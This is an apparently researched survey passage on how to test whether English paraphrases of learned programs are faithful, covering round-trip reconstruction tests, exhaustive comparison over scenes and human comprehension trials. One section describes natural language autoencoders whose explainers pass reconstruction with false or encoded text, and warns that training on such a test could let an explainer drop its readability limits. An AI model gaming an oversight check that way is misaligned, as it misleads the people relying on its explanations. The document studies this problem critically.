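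These systems were built for ordinary software, but small concept programs should be easier to test because a script can generate thousands of object lists and run a function on all of them.

*ShapeLib* (2025) builds a library of functions for three-dimensional shapes from a person's descriptions of the functions they want and a few example shapes. A language model helps write the code, and the system checks the results against the geometry of the examples. Each function therefore starts with a meaning that a person chose, so it does not need to be named afterwards. However, the library contains only functions that somebody thought to ask for, whereas Stitch can find useful patterns that nobody had noticed.

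## Testing a paraphrase by rebuilding the program from it

An English sentence can't be run on thousands of object lists as a learned function can, so a round-trip test turns the sentence back into code. One language model, the explainer, reads the program and writes a paraphrase. Another, the reconstructor, writes a new program from the paraphrase without seeing the original. Ordinary software then runs both programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs.

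The rebuilt program can be written differently from the original. Given "all objects are cyan", a reconstructor might write a program that counts the objects of other colours and checks whether the count is zero. This program gives the same answer as `all_cyan` for every scene, so the paraphrase passes.

Researchers have tried the test on game strategies and on fitted equations, and both are useful guides to how it would work on visual concepts.

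### Rebuilding game strategies

People who build program learners often claim that the programs are easy to interpret, and usually support the claim by printing an example. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a cheap measurement instead, which they call LINT. Their main programs are policies for MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which each player gathers resources, builds structures and trains units. A policy reads the state of the game and chooses an action for each unit. GPT-4 played three roles:

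1. The explainer describes the policy in plain English. Its instructions rule out programming jargon and line-by-line description.
2. The verifier answers yes or no to whether the explanation contains jargon or step-by-step programming instructions. If the answer is yes, the explainer tries again.
3. The reconstructor writes a policy from the explanation and a description of the programming language.

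The score for a set of n programs is the average similarity between each original and its rebuilt version:

```
LINT = (1/n) × sum of B(original, rebuilt) over the n programs
```

B can be any measure, from 0 to 1, of how similarly the original and rebuilt policies behave. One version, action agreement, is the share of game states in which the rebuilt policy chooses the same action as the original. These are all the states in which the original had to act during matches against ten opponents. Another version compares the results of the ten matches.

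Bashir and colleagues tested 20 policies that a self-play algorithm had written. The table compares each original with its rebuilt version and with policies unrelated to the explanation.

| Policy compared with the original | Same action | Same match result |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the explanation | 0.940 | 0.840 |
| The most similar code among the other 19 | 0.799 | 0.600 |
| A random choice from the other 19 | 0.733 | 0.615 |
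| A random policy learned for another map | 0.564 | 0.470 |

A random policy from the same pool already chooses the same action 73% of the time. All 20 policies come from a single training run, and many actions in any match are just workers collecting resources. The explanation raises agreement to 94%, closing about 78% of the gap between 73% and full agreement. The evidence from match results is weaker. Choosing the policy in the pool with the most similar match statistics reproduced 77% of the results, and the margin of error for this figure overlaps with the one for the 84% figure.

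To test whether the score falls when a program becomes harder to read, Bashir and colleagues also padded the policies with lines that have no effect on play. Action agreement fell from about 0.94 to 0.87 with ten useless lines and to 0.73 with 23, no better than for a random policy from the pool. The padding didn't change the policies' behaviour, so the fall reflects how well GPT-4 could find that behaviour in the code and convey it. The score alone doesn't show whether the explainer or the reconstructor failed.

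A further test used ten ordinary C programs and ten deliberately unreadable ones that solve the same problems. GPT-4 rebuilt all of the readable programs from their explanations and none of the unreadable ones. But the problems were familiar, such as sorting and computing factorials, so a model could write most of the programs from a bare statement of the task. The perfect score on the readable programs is therefore weak evidence that their explanations were detailed.

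### What the best of five attempts can hide

A language model's output varies, so LINT has the reconstructor write five programs from each explanation and keeps the one closest to the original. This prevents an occasional coding slip from spoiling the score, but it also makes ambiguous explanations look clear. Suppose a sentence has two readings and the reconstructor picks the intended one half the time. The chance that at least one of five attempts is right is:

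```
1 - (1/2)^5 = 31/32 = 97%
```

Since only one of the five attempts has to succeed, an explanation passes 67% of the time even if the model rebuilding the program picks the intended reading only one time in five. GPT-4's ambiguous sentence about cubes and brown objects would probably pass. Reporting all five results would be more useful, because disagreement among them suggests that readers may disagree too. The rule also makes explanations look better in the comparison with a random policy, which gets only one draw.

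An explanation can also leave out something important and still pass. Bashir and colleagues print a policy that trains workers in an inner loop, which gives that training priority over everything else. They tell the explainer that the order of priorities is the most important part of the explanation. But GPT-4's explanation doesn't mention that workers come first, and the rebuilt policy gives them no special priority.

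The two policies still behaved identically in the test. When the player is training workers, they can't yet do anything else that uses resources, so the priority makes no difference. It might matter on a map where players start with more resources. The test covered only states that arose in matches on one map, so it doesn't guarantee that the policies agree in other states.

### Rebuilding equations

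Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, use the round trip to choose how detailed an explanation should be. They work with symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements. An explainer describes the formula in English, and a model they call the validator turns the description back into a formula. Their faithfulness gap is the largest difference between the two:

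```
δ(g, f) = maximum over all inputs x of |g(x) - f(x)|
```

Here f is the original formula and g is the formula the explanation implies, in practice the one the validator extracts. Because the gap is a maximum rather than an average, a large difference on one input is enough to fail an explanation. In the experiments, an explanation passes if the gap is at most 2% of the standard deviation of the data. The maximum over all inputs would be hard to find, so the software takes the largest difference over 200 random inputs.

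The explainer begins with very little detail and adds more only if the explanation fails:

| Level | What the explanation should cover |
|---|---|
| 0 | The overall trend and the direction of effects |
| 1 | Each term and the direction of its influence |
| 2 | The relative size of the effects |
| 3 | Curved relationships and interactions |
| 4 | A full mathematical account, term by term |

The validator makes up to two attempts at each level. The process stops as soon as an attempt passes, and counts as a failure if none has passed by the end of level 4.

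Mayrhuber and colleagues ran this process 250 times, with ten fitted formulas for each of five datasets and five runs per formula. Overall, 84% of runs ended in a pass.

| Dataset | Runs that passed | Median level of the passes |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 80% | 1 |
| Friedman #1 | 62% | 2 |
| Friedman #2 | 100% | 1 |
| Synthetic polynomial | 88% | 2 |
| Synthetic trigonometric | 90% | 1 |

Both roles used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024 that ran on an ordinary computer. For four of the five datasets, the level needed varied more between repeated runs on the same formula than between runs on different formulas. The main obstacle was therefore the model's unreliability, and a stronger model would probably pass more often.

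The trigonometric formulas fit their data poorly, accounting for as little as 12% of the variation, yet 90% of the runs passed. A poor fit should not cause a run to fail, because the test only compares the explanation with the formula.

### How directions could convey coefficients

Surprisingly, 143 of the 210 passes came at level 0 or 1. Explanations at those levels are meant to give only the terms and the directions of their effects, which isn't enough to recover a formula with coefficients.

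Suppose the formula is 3a - 2b, where a and b each range from 0 to 10. The description "the result rises with a and falls with b" fits a - b equally well. When a is 10 and b is 0, 3a - 2b gives 30 and a - b gives 10, an error of 20. The standard deviation of 3a - 2b over these inputs is about 10.4, which makes the tolerance about 0.21, so the error is nearly 100 times the tolerance.

Some of the 143 early passes are easy to explain, because the fitted formula for Friedman #2 was always the product of two inputs, with no coefficients to recover. But that dataset accounts for only 50 runs, so at least 93 of the early passes came from other datasets. The diabetes formulas are weighted sums, which do have coefficients, yet at least half of their 40 passes came at level 0 or 1.

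For the validator's second attempt, Mayrhuber and colleagues also showed it its previous wrong formula and the size of the error. If that formula was too high by the same amount everywhere, the size of the error was almost enough to correct it, so a pass on the second attempt doesn't measure the explanation alone. But most passes came on the first attempt, so this feedback can't be the main reason the validator passed.

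The most likely reason is that the explanations contained the numbers. The explainer is given the whole formula, and the levels specify what to include without clearly forbidding anything else. A model that has to name the term 3a may write "3a". Searching the early explanations for numerals would show whether they contain the coefficients. If they do, a pass at level 1 shows that a sentence can convey a formula, but it doesn't support Mayrhuber and colleagues' conclusion that a simple description was enough. LINT's verifier would not have detected this either, because its explainer is allowed to use numbers.

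### Comparing concept programs on every possible scene

Concept programs have an advantage over strategies and equations, because the number of inputs is small enough to try them all. In CURI, an object has one of two sizes, eight colours, three shapes and two materials:

```
2 × 8 × 3 × 2 = 96 kinds of object
```

A scene contains two to five objects, and the same kind may occur more than once. If position doesn't matter, the number of different scenes with k objects is the binomial coefficient C(96 + k - 1, k):

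| Objects | Calculation | Different scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | C(97, 2) | 4,656 |
| 3 | C(98, 3) | 152,096 |
| 4 | C(99, 4) | 3,764,376 |
| 5 | C(100, 5) | 75,287,520 |
| Total | | 79,208,648 |

Comparing two programs on the full list would take about 80 seconds at a million scenes per second. If both programs use only colour and shape, there are 24 kinds of object to consider, and the list shrinks to 118,730 scenes.

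GPT-4's sentence about cubes and brown objects shows why the full list is worth using. The original program computes rule A, "all objects are cubes or all objects are brown", but a reconstructor could read the sentence as rule B, "each object is a cube or brown".

Suppose each of the three objects in a random scene is equally likely to have any of the 24 combinations of colour and shape. Eight of these combinations are cubes, three are brown, and one is both, so ten are "a cube or brown". Size and material don't affect either rule.

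```
all scenes:        24 × 24 × 24                 = 13,824
accepted by A:     8×8×8 + 3×3×3 - 1×1×1        = 538
accepted by B:     10 × 10 × 10                 = 1,000
accepted by B only:  1,000 - 538                = 462
```

The subtraction in the second line avoids counting a scene of three brown cubes twice. Every scene that satisfies A also satisfies B, so the rules disagree on 462 scenes, or 3.3% of the total. They agree on the other 96.7%, but a program that always returns false would agree with A on 96.1% of scenes, because few random scenes satisfy A.

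The error rate among scenes that fit the sentence is more informative. Of the 1,000 scenes that satisfy B, the original program rejects 462, or 46%. Someone who understood the paraphrase as B would therefore be wrong almost half the time when they expected the program to accept a scene. Balanced accuracy, the measure that Wüst and colleagues use for Pix2Code, would hide this problem. B scores about 98% as a prediction of A, because it accepts every scene that A accepts and only a small share of the many scenes that A rejects.

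These percentages depend on the choice of scenes. On the full list of 79,208,648 scenes, most of which have five objects, the rules disagree on 779,800. That is about 1% of all scenes, but 64% of those that satisfy B. Whether two programs ever disagree does not depend on how common each scene is, so a paraphrase should pass only if the two programs agree on every scene.

A small random sample may not contain any disagreement. Twenty random three-object scenes would miss the difference between A and B about half the time, while 200 would almost always reveal it. Rarer differences require far larger samples. Pix2Code's program for "more than two blue objects" omits the intended concept's requirement of a fourth object, so the two differ only on scenes that consist of exactly three blue objects. If a paraphrase of the program wrongly included that requirement, 200 random scenes of two to five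 objects would miss the mistake about 91% of the time. A complete comparison would find all 364 scenes in the full list that consist of exactly three blue objects.

It would also produce a specific counterexample. For rules A and B, one of the smallest is a scene with a gray cube and a brown sphere. A person who can't read code can look at that scene and judge whether the sentence fits it, then compare that judgment with the program's answer. This also helps when a correct sentence fails the test because the reconstructor misread it.

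The method is impractical for CURI concepts that involve position, such as one that requires a sphere and an object whose y-coordinate is 7. If objects could stand anywhere on an eight-by-eight grid, there would be about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> scenes, far too many to try. The list also stops at five objects, so the test can't distinguish "more than two blue objects" from "three, four or five blue objects", which differ only on scenes with six or more blue objects.

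An alternative is to prove that the programs are equivalent. Karia and colleagues used automatic theorem provers to compare each formula with the version rebuilt from its English translation. A proof covers every possible scene, of any size, without testing them one by one. But no procedure can settle every comparison in logic with "all" and "some", and 0.66% of their comparisons timed out.

### Mistakes that cancel out

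Even a perfect comparison checks only that the rebuilt program matches the original. The sentence in between can still be wrong if the reconstructor's mistake reverses the explainer's. Karia and colleagues estimate how often this happens:

```
chance of a false pass = (1 - p_I) × (1 - p_A) × p_H
```

Here p_I is the chance that the model puts the formula into English correctly, p_A is the chance that it translates the English back correctly, and p_H is the chance that a faulty translation of a wrong sentence happens to restore the original formula. If p_I and p_A are both 90% and p_H is 10%, a false pass occurs once in 1,000 attempts.

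Multiplying the probabilities like this treats the mistakes as independent. But Karia and colleagues deliberately use the same model in both directions, and so do LINT and the study of equations. Suppose a model wrongly believes that `gt?` means "at least" instead of "more than". It would make this round trip:

```
original:    gt? (number of blue objects) 2      more than two
paraphrase:  "There are at least two blue objects."
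rebuilt:     gt? (number of blue objects) 2      more than two
```

The sentence is wrong, since the program rejects a scene with two blue objects, but the rebuilt program is identical to the original. If 10% of the model's sentences are wrong and every wrong one contains a misreading of this kind, the rate of false passes is 10%, a hundred times the estimate above. Karia and colleagues argue that repeating the round trip makes false passes even rarer. This works for random errors, but a model that consistently misreads `gt?` will pass however many times the round trip is repeated.

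Using a different model for the reconstruction would make matching mistakes less likely but would not rule them out, because models learn from much of the same text and may interpret an ambiguous sentence the same way. If both models take "either cubes or brown" to mean rule A, the sentence passes the test, although many people might read it as rule B.

Shared instructions can cause the same problem even when the models are different. For Pix2Code's raw programs, both models need the key to the colour codes. If the key wrongly listed 1 as green instead of blue, the explainer would write "more than two green objects", the reconstructor would turn "green" back into 1, and the test would miss the error. In its four published errors, by contrast, Gemini had the correct key but wrote the wrong words, so a reconstructor that read those words correctly would have produced a different program each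 time.

### Sentences that identify a program without explaining it

A paraphrase can also pass because it is code in disguise. This sentence contains no symbols from the DSL:

```
Look at the sixth number for each item, and answer yes if it is always 7.
```

If a paraphrase of Pix2Code's program for "all objects are cyan" identifies the colour only as the sixth in the list, any competent reconstructor could rebuild the program from it, but a reader without the key wouldn't know that the colour is cyan.

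The instructions used in round-trip tests encourage models to write formal language out in words. Bashir and colleagues ask for an explanation from which "another instance of LLM can rewrite this program", and Karia and colleagues ask for a description that allows someone to reconstruct the formula. As precautions, LINT uses a verifier, and Karia and colleagues use scripts to block explanations that copy parts of the formula. But such scripts can't block this kind of text. An illustration from Karia and colleagues describes a formula as "a conjunction of propositions" that simplifies by "Idempotence", which is correct English but wouldn't help most people much.

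Training the models to pass the test increases the danger. Bashir and colleagues warn against using LINT as a training goal, because the explainer could start to ignore the restrictions that keep its text interpretable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did train two models on a round trip, but it starts with a language model's activations rather than a program. One model turns the activations into English, and the other turns the English back into activations. Training rewards them for recovering the original activations.

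Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this goal does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activations. To keep it readable, they first train both models on summaries written by Claude and then penalise the explainer for drifting from that style. When they deleted individual claims from the explanations, removing true claims generally damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims in a single explanation were true.

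*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes a more direct test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One pair of models started from Claude's sensible summaries and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. By the end of training, the first pair recovered 70% of the variation in the activations and the second recovered 68%. Yet a separate model judged 99.3% of the second pair's claims to be implausible, compared with 92.4% of the first pair's.

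False text probably worked so well for two reasons. The explanations nearly always quoted the last word of the original passage correctly, and that word carries much of the information. The false claims may also have varied with the passage in a regular way, so that the reconstructor could learn to decode them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, conclude that a successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify the original, not that the text describes it truly.

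For concept programs, the equivalent would be an explainer that always writes "green" for cyan and a reconstructor that has learned to reverse the substitution. Two models that have never trained together are unlikely to develop such a code on their own, which is a strong reason to keep the reconstructor out of the explainer's training. Shared instructions can still create a mild version. In LINT, the prompts for both the explainer and the reconstructor link the phrase "highest priority" to actions inside nested loops. The phrase is meaningful to players too, but unlike a human reader, the reconstructor has been told how to turn it back into code.

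### Object lists are not images

The test compares the programs on every possible scene, but each scene is just a list of objects. It doesn't use images or the extractor that turns them into lists, so it can't detect the extractor's errors. If the extractor labels green objects cyan, both programs make the same mistakes, and the paraphrase "all objects are cyan" still passes on all 79,208,648 lists.

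With a Vision-Language Program, the test can catch a paraphrase that mentions a surfboard when the program only checks for "holding". It can't check what "round" means, because the original and rebuilt programs both pass the word to the same vision-language model.

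## Trials of whether people understand the programs and explanations

A language model that rebuilds a program from a sentence is only a stand-in for a human reader. Trials with people can measure whether an explanation helps them do something they couldn't do without it. Donald Michie proposed this standard in 1988, and *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes his three grades of machine learning. A weak learner predicts better as it sees more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches this to a person, who then does better than people who have only studied the examples.

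Pix2Code and Vision-Language Programs are strong learners by this scale because they write their concepts as programs. Wüst and colleagues ran no user study, so it is unknown whether either is ultra-strong.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, express Michie's highest grade as a difference between two groups:

```
E_ex = C_ex - C
```

C is the average accuracy on new cases for people who learned from examples alone, and C_ex is the average for people who also had an explanation. The explanation effect, E_ex, is C_ex minus C, so if the groups score 60% and 75%, the effect is 15 percentage points. An explanation is beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative. Two groups rarely score exactly the same, so a trial also needs a statistical test to check whether the difference could be due to chance.

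### A rule that students could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues tested rules written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. In simplified notation, one of them is:

```
p(X, Y)   if  p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y)
p1(X, Y)  if  father(X, Y)
p1(X, Y)  if  mother(X, Y)
```

The last two lines make X a `p1` of Y if X is Y's father or mother, so `p1` means "parent". The first line makes X a `p` of Y if X is a parent of some Z who is a parent of Y, so `p` means "grandparent".

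For the main trial, the researchers disguised this rule as a problem in made-up chemistry. Of 22 students who tried to find the rule from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven. They then read the rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the same kind of examples, and their average rose to 5.24. Another 21 students, who saw the rules from the start, averaged 4.33.

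The fairest estimate of the effect compares 4.33 with the unaided students' 1.76, because the students who scored 5.24 had already worked through one round of questions. Some of the difference may reflect unanswered questions. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would have earned about 2.5 points, which is more than the unaided students scored but well below 4.33.

All these students had studied Prolog, and they read the program itself rather than an English version. The trial is therefore good evidence that trained readers can apply a short learned program, but it provides little evidence about other readers.

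In an earlier experiment with 78 students, Muggleton and colleagues varied how they wrote the family rules. Programs with meaningful names, such as `father`, were easier to understand than programs with names such as `q1`. Helper rules like `p1` made less difference. A helper reduces the definition of "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three, but it brought only a marginal improvement, and only under the hardest conditions (p = 0.09). Learned libraries like those of Pix2Code and LILO contain many such helpers, which shorten the search for a program but don't always make the program easier for a person to read.

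### When an explanation does harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues used a disguised version of noughts and crosses called the Island Game. Players take turns occupying nine territories, and win by holding all three territories on one island or three with the same resource. A learning system produced rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned these into short texts with pictures of the board.

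They compared 29 people who received the explanations with 29 who learned from examples alone. The results depended on how far ahead the player had to look:

| Task | Idea behind the learned rule | Result with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a set of three | No clear difference |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs while the opponent has none | Better than without (p = 0.028) |
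| Win in three moves | Make one pair, then reach a two-move win | Performance fell (p = 0.005) |

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window". A rule must be short enough for people to learn, and applying it must take less mental effort than solving the problem unaided. The one-move rule saves no effort, because it describes what a player would look for anyway. The two-move rule replaces looking ahead with counting pairs, which works because an opponent can block only one of two pairs. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full. From participants' descriptions of their strategies, the researchers estimate that the longest rule people can learn is about two clauses for those recruited online and four for students.

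The idea is plausible, but the trial doesn't test it independently, because the limits come from people in the same study. The researchers also chose the 58 players from a group of 90 because their initial scores were middling. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, which the researchers attribute partly to adults already playing well.

### Explanations written by language models

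People had to write the Island Game texts by hand, and a new subject would need new texts. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025, revised September 2026), Ai, Langer and colleagues tried to automate this step with language models and tested the result on people.

The lessons were about finding a single faulty gate in an electrical circuit whose lightbulb has gone out. A person can supply power at one of several test points. If the bulb lights up, the fault lies before that point, and otherwise it lies after it. The best first test splits the suspected gates as evenly as possible. The researchers scored each choice by the information it would provide:

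```
p = suspects in the smaller group / all suspects
information = -p × log2(p) - (1 - p) × log2(1 - p)
```

With eight suspects, a test that separates four from four provides 1 bit of information. A test that separates two from six provides 0.81 bits, and one that separates one from seven provides 0.54. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available test always scored 1.

A rule learner produced five logic programs, each building on earlier ones. The last program picks the test with the most even split. Two small coding models described the programs in plain English, and a reasoning model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combined the descriptions into an explanation. Three models then rated the explanations from 1 to 10. Human experts read the top-rated quarter and chose one explanation for each of three lessons, prioritizing correctness over the rating.

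This screening was necessary because some flawed explanations had high ratings. For one lesson, other highly rated explanations ignored the structure of the circuit. In another case, DeepSeek R1 wrote an explanation without the coding models' descriptions and recommended a strategy that fails on many circuits, but the three judges gave it 8, 6 and 9.

The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took unusually long. Of the 144 who remained, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also read the model-written explanations, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose which test to run first in each of 15 problems. Five were about circuits, five about finding a blockage in water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The pipe and list problems tested whether people could apply the strategy to something new.

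The preregistered main analysis found no significant difference between the three groups in any subject (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists), so it gave no evidence that either kind of explanation improved on learning alone. A small benefit remains possible, because a comparison of 40 people with 62 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.57 standard deviations.

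### What the exploratory analysis found

Ai, Langer and colleagues also looked for effects in smaller groups, in analyses they label exploratory. They divided the participants by their score on the first trial and found a difference among the 56 who started well. In the circuit problems, those who read the expert-written texts scored 1.08 standard deviations above those who had no explanation (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons) and 0.97 above those who read the model-written texts. The model-written texts gave no advantage over learning alone (p = 0.75).

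These results justify another study but are not reliable enough to depend on. The three groups had only about 19 people each, 56 in total. When participants were divided further by reading time, the expert texts had an advantage with lists among slower readers, but with pipes among faster readers, and only on difficult problems. Such inconsistent patterns are common when researchers examine many subgroups. The 15 problems also came after the lessons, so if the first trial was one of them, a good start could partly reflect the explanation rather than ability.

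Still, the texts differ in length and terminology, which could matter. For the third lesson, the experts used 38 words to tell people to compare the two groups for each test and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The model-written explanation gives the same advice in more than 300 words and introduces four named tools, including a "Group Size Calculator", its name for counting the gates. The prompt called for a concise explanation but also required a name for each part of the strategy.

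The models in this trial are well behind today's best. A newer model might write better explanations, especially if told to stay under 40 words. But the experts had already removed incorrect explanations, so accuracy alone would probably not be enough.

### Ratings by models and learning by people

The judges were told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and several of these criteria favour longer answers. When the researchers applied their system to the Island Game and to a sorting task, the judges rated its explanations well above the handwritten ones from earlier trials (p < 0.001), although the handwritten explanations had helped people win the Island Game in two moves.

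Ai, Langer and colleagues conclude that ratings by language models don't predict how much people learn. Their evidence is indirect, because they never had both models and people compare the same two texts. In the circuit lessons, the model judges used the experts' texts as reference answers instead of rating them alongside the other texts. In the Island Game, no player saw the model-written explanations. The handwritten texts were also designed to accompany pictures, but the judges' prompt contained only text.

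Explanations that the judges rated in the top quarter gave 62 people no measurable advantage, so a high rating cannot replace a trial with people. The same applies to paraphrases of concept programs, where a judge that rewards detail might rate a paragraph about lists and attributes above "all objects are cyan".

### Following a rule and checking one

People can benefit from automatically written instructions that tell them directly what to do. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, asked 42 people to click on points in a diagram according to a fixed strategy. Half had a flowchart for checking whether a click was allowed, and half had two sentences about what to click first and what to click next. People with the sentences followed the strategy in 85.2% of clicks and took 21 seconds per problem, compared with 68.8% and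 32 seconds for people with the flowchart.

The researchers had written those two sentences themselves. They then built an algorithm that rearranges a learned formula into ordered steps and translates the steps with a dictionary rather than a language model. In a second experiment, the resulting instructions significantly improved people's decisions when planning a road trip and choosing a mortgage.

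Following a rule means applying it to the case at hand. Checking a rule means deciding whether it could go wrong in any case, which is much harder. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. Their 62 participants saw the starting position in a game of capture the flag and a rule that limited the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. A simplified rule might be:

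```
F[0,10](blue is at the flag)  and  G[0,20](blue is not next to red)
```

`F` means "at some point in this period" and `G` means "throughout this period". The rule is invalid, though it sounds sensible, because blue must also carry the flag home to win. A plan in which blue reaches the flag and stays there obeys the rule but doesn't win.

Participants chose between "valid" and two reasons for "invalid", and averaged 45% correct, compared with about 33% for guessing. Each rule appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. The format made no significant difference, although people preferred the text. People still had to think through what the rule allowed when its symbols were translated into words.

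Most participants tended to approve the rules, so they were usually right when a rule was valid and usually wrong when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people imagine one winning plan and stop looking. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 people who had it were just as confident when wrong as when right.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable. None had tested that claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

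They recommended better training, and Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested one kind in a follow-up with the same short title, *STL*. Before judging a rule, some of the 55 participants had to draw either three winning paths that obeyed it or one losing path. For some of those who drew paths, software checked whether each path obeyed the rule.

| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% |
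| Drawing | 66% |
| Drawing with automatic checks | 67% |

This test had only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%, and the scores can't be compared directly with the earlier 45%. The differences between the groups were not significant, although drawing roughly doubled the time people spent. This was a single session, and longer training might do more. Siu and colleagues review older studies of Z, another formal language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly.

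### What carries over to visual concepts

None of these trials used visual concepts. Many concept programs should be easier to follow than the rules about circuits or games, because they are short, describe things people can see and involve no sequence of events. Anyone who reads "all objects are cyan" can predict the program's answer for a scene by looking at the colours.

But such a sentence may not teach people much, because many would find the concept from the examples anyway. The trial with noughts and crosses had the same problem. If the idea of a cognitive window is right, explanations should help most with concepts that are hard to discover but easy to apply. Bongard's puzzles would be a good source of such concepts, since the average person solves fewer than half of them.

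Checking a concept program is likely to remain difficult. For example, Pix2Code's program for "more than two blue objects" leaves out part of the intended concept, which also requires a fourth object. A reader might imagine three blue cubes and a gray sphere, see that the program correctly accepts them, and approve it. Only a scene with three blue objects and nothing else reveals the mistake. Siu and colleagues describe this error, in which people rely on one successful example instead of searching for failures.

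Keeping the program short may not prevent this. The rules in Siu and colleagues' trial had 17 to 49 symbols, and their length had no significant effect on accuracy. Familiar words may even encourage careless reading. In the studies of Z, experts resorted to everyday reasoning when a specification referred to real things, and concept programs also refer to real things, such as cubes, colours and people holding surfboards.

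Michie's standard also needs a change before it can measure whether people understand a concept program. It is based on whether people get better at the task, which makes sense if the learned rule is correct. Suppose the intended concept is "all objects are metal" but the system has learned `all_cyan`. Someone who reads an accurate paraphrase of the program will accept a scene of cyan rubber cubes, which is wrong for the intended concept but correctly predicts the system's answer. The explanation effect could therefore be negative even though the reader has understood the system perfectly.

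A trial should score people's answers twice, once against the intended labels and once against the program's output. The second score corresponds to Mayne and colleagues' measure of faithfulness. Test scenes that the program and the intended concept label differently would be the most informative, because the two scores are the same on all other scenes.

### Experts and automatic checkers

Programs can be useful even if most people can't read them. In a pilot of the family-rules experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave the Prolog programs to 16 computer science students with strong backgrounds in logic, and 13 answered every question correctly. Someone with these skills could also edit a concept program, as Wüst and colleagues did when they removed the number for cyan from Pix2Code's library.

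However, the experts' overconfidence in the capture-the-flag trial shows the risk of relying on reading alone. A program's greater advantage is that software can run it. In the follow-up trial, participants applied a rule to a single case at a time, and 108 of the 506 paths they drew broke the rule. The automatic checker caught these mistakes immediately.

Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could also find unusual cases and show them to people. For many concept programs, a script could find these cases with the same exhaustive search used in a round-trip test.

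*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system that learns temporal-logic formulas from a teacher who never has to read them. The teacher only labels example sequences and answers questions in ordinary language.

A concept learner could work the same way. If its candidate programs were "more than two blue objects" and "more than two blue objects and at least four objects in total", it could show the user a scene containing three blue objects and nothing else, and ask whether it is a positive example. Either answer would eliminate one program. The user would need to know the concept but wouldn't need to read code. The method would miss a mistake shared by every candidate, because the learner would ask only about scenes on which the candidates disagree.
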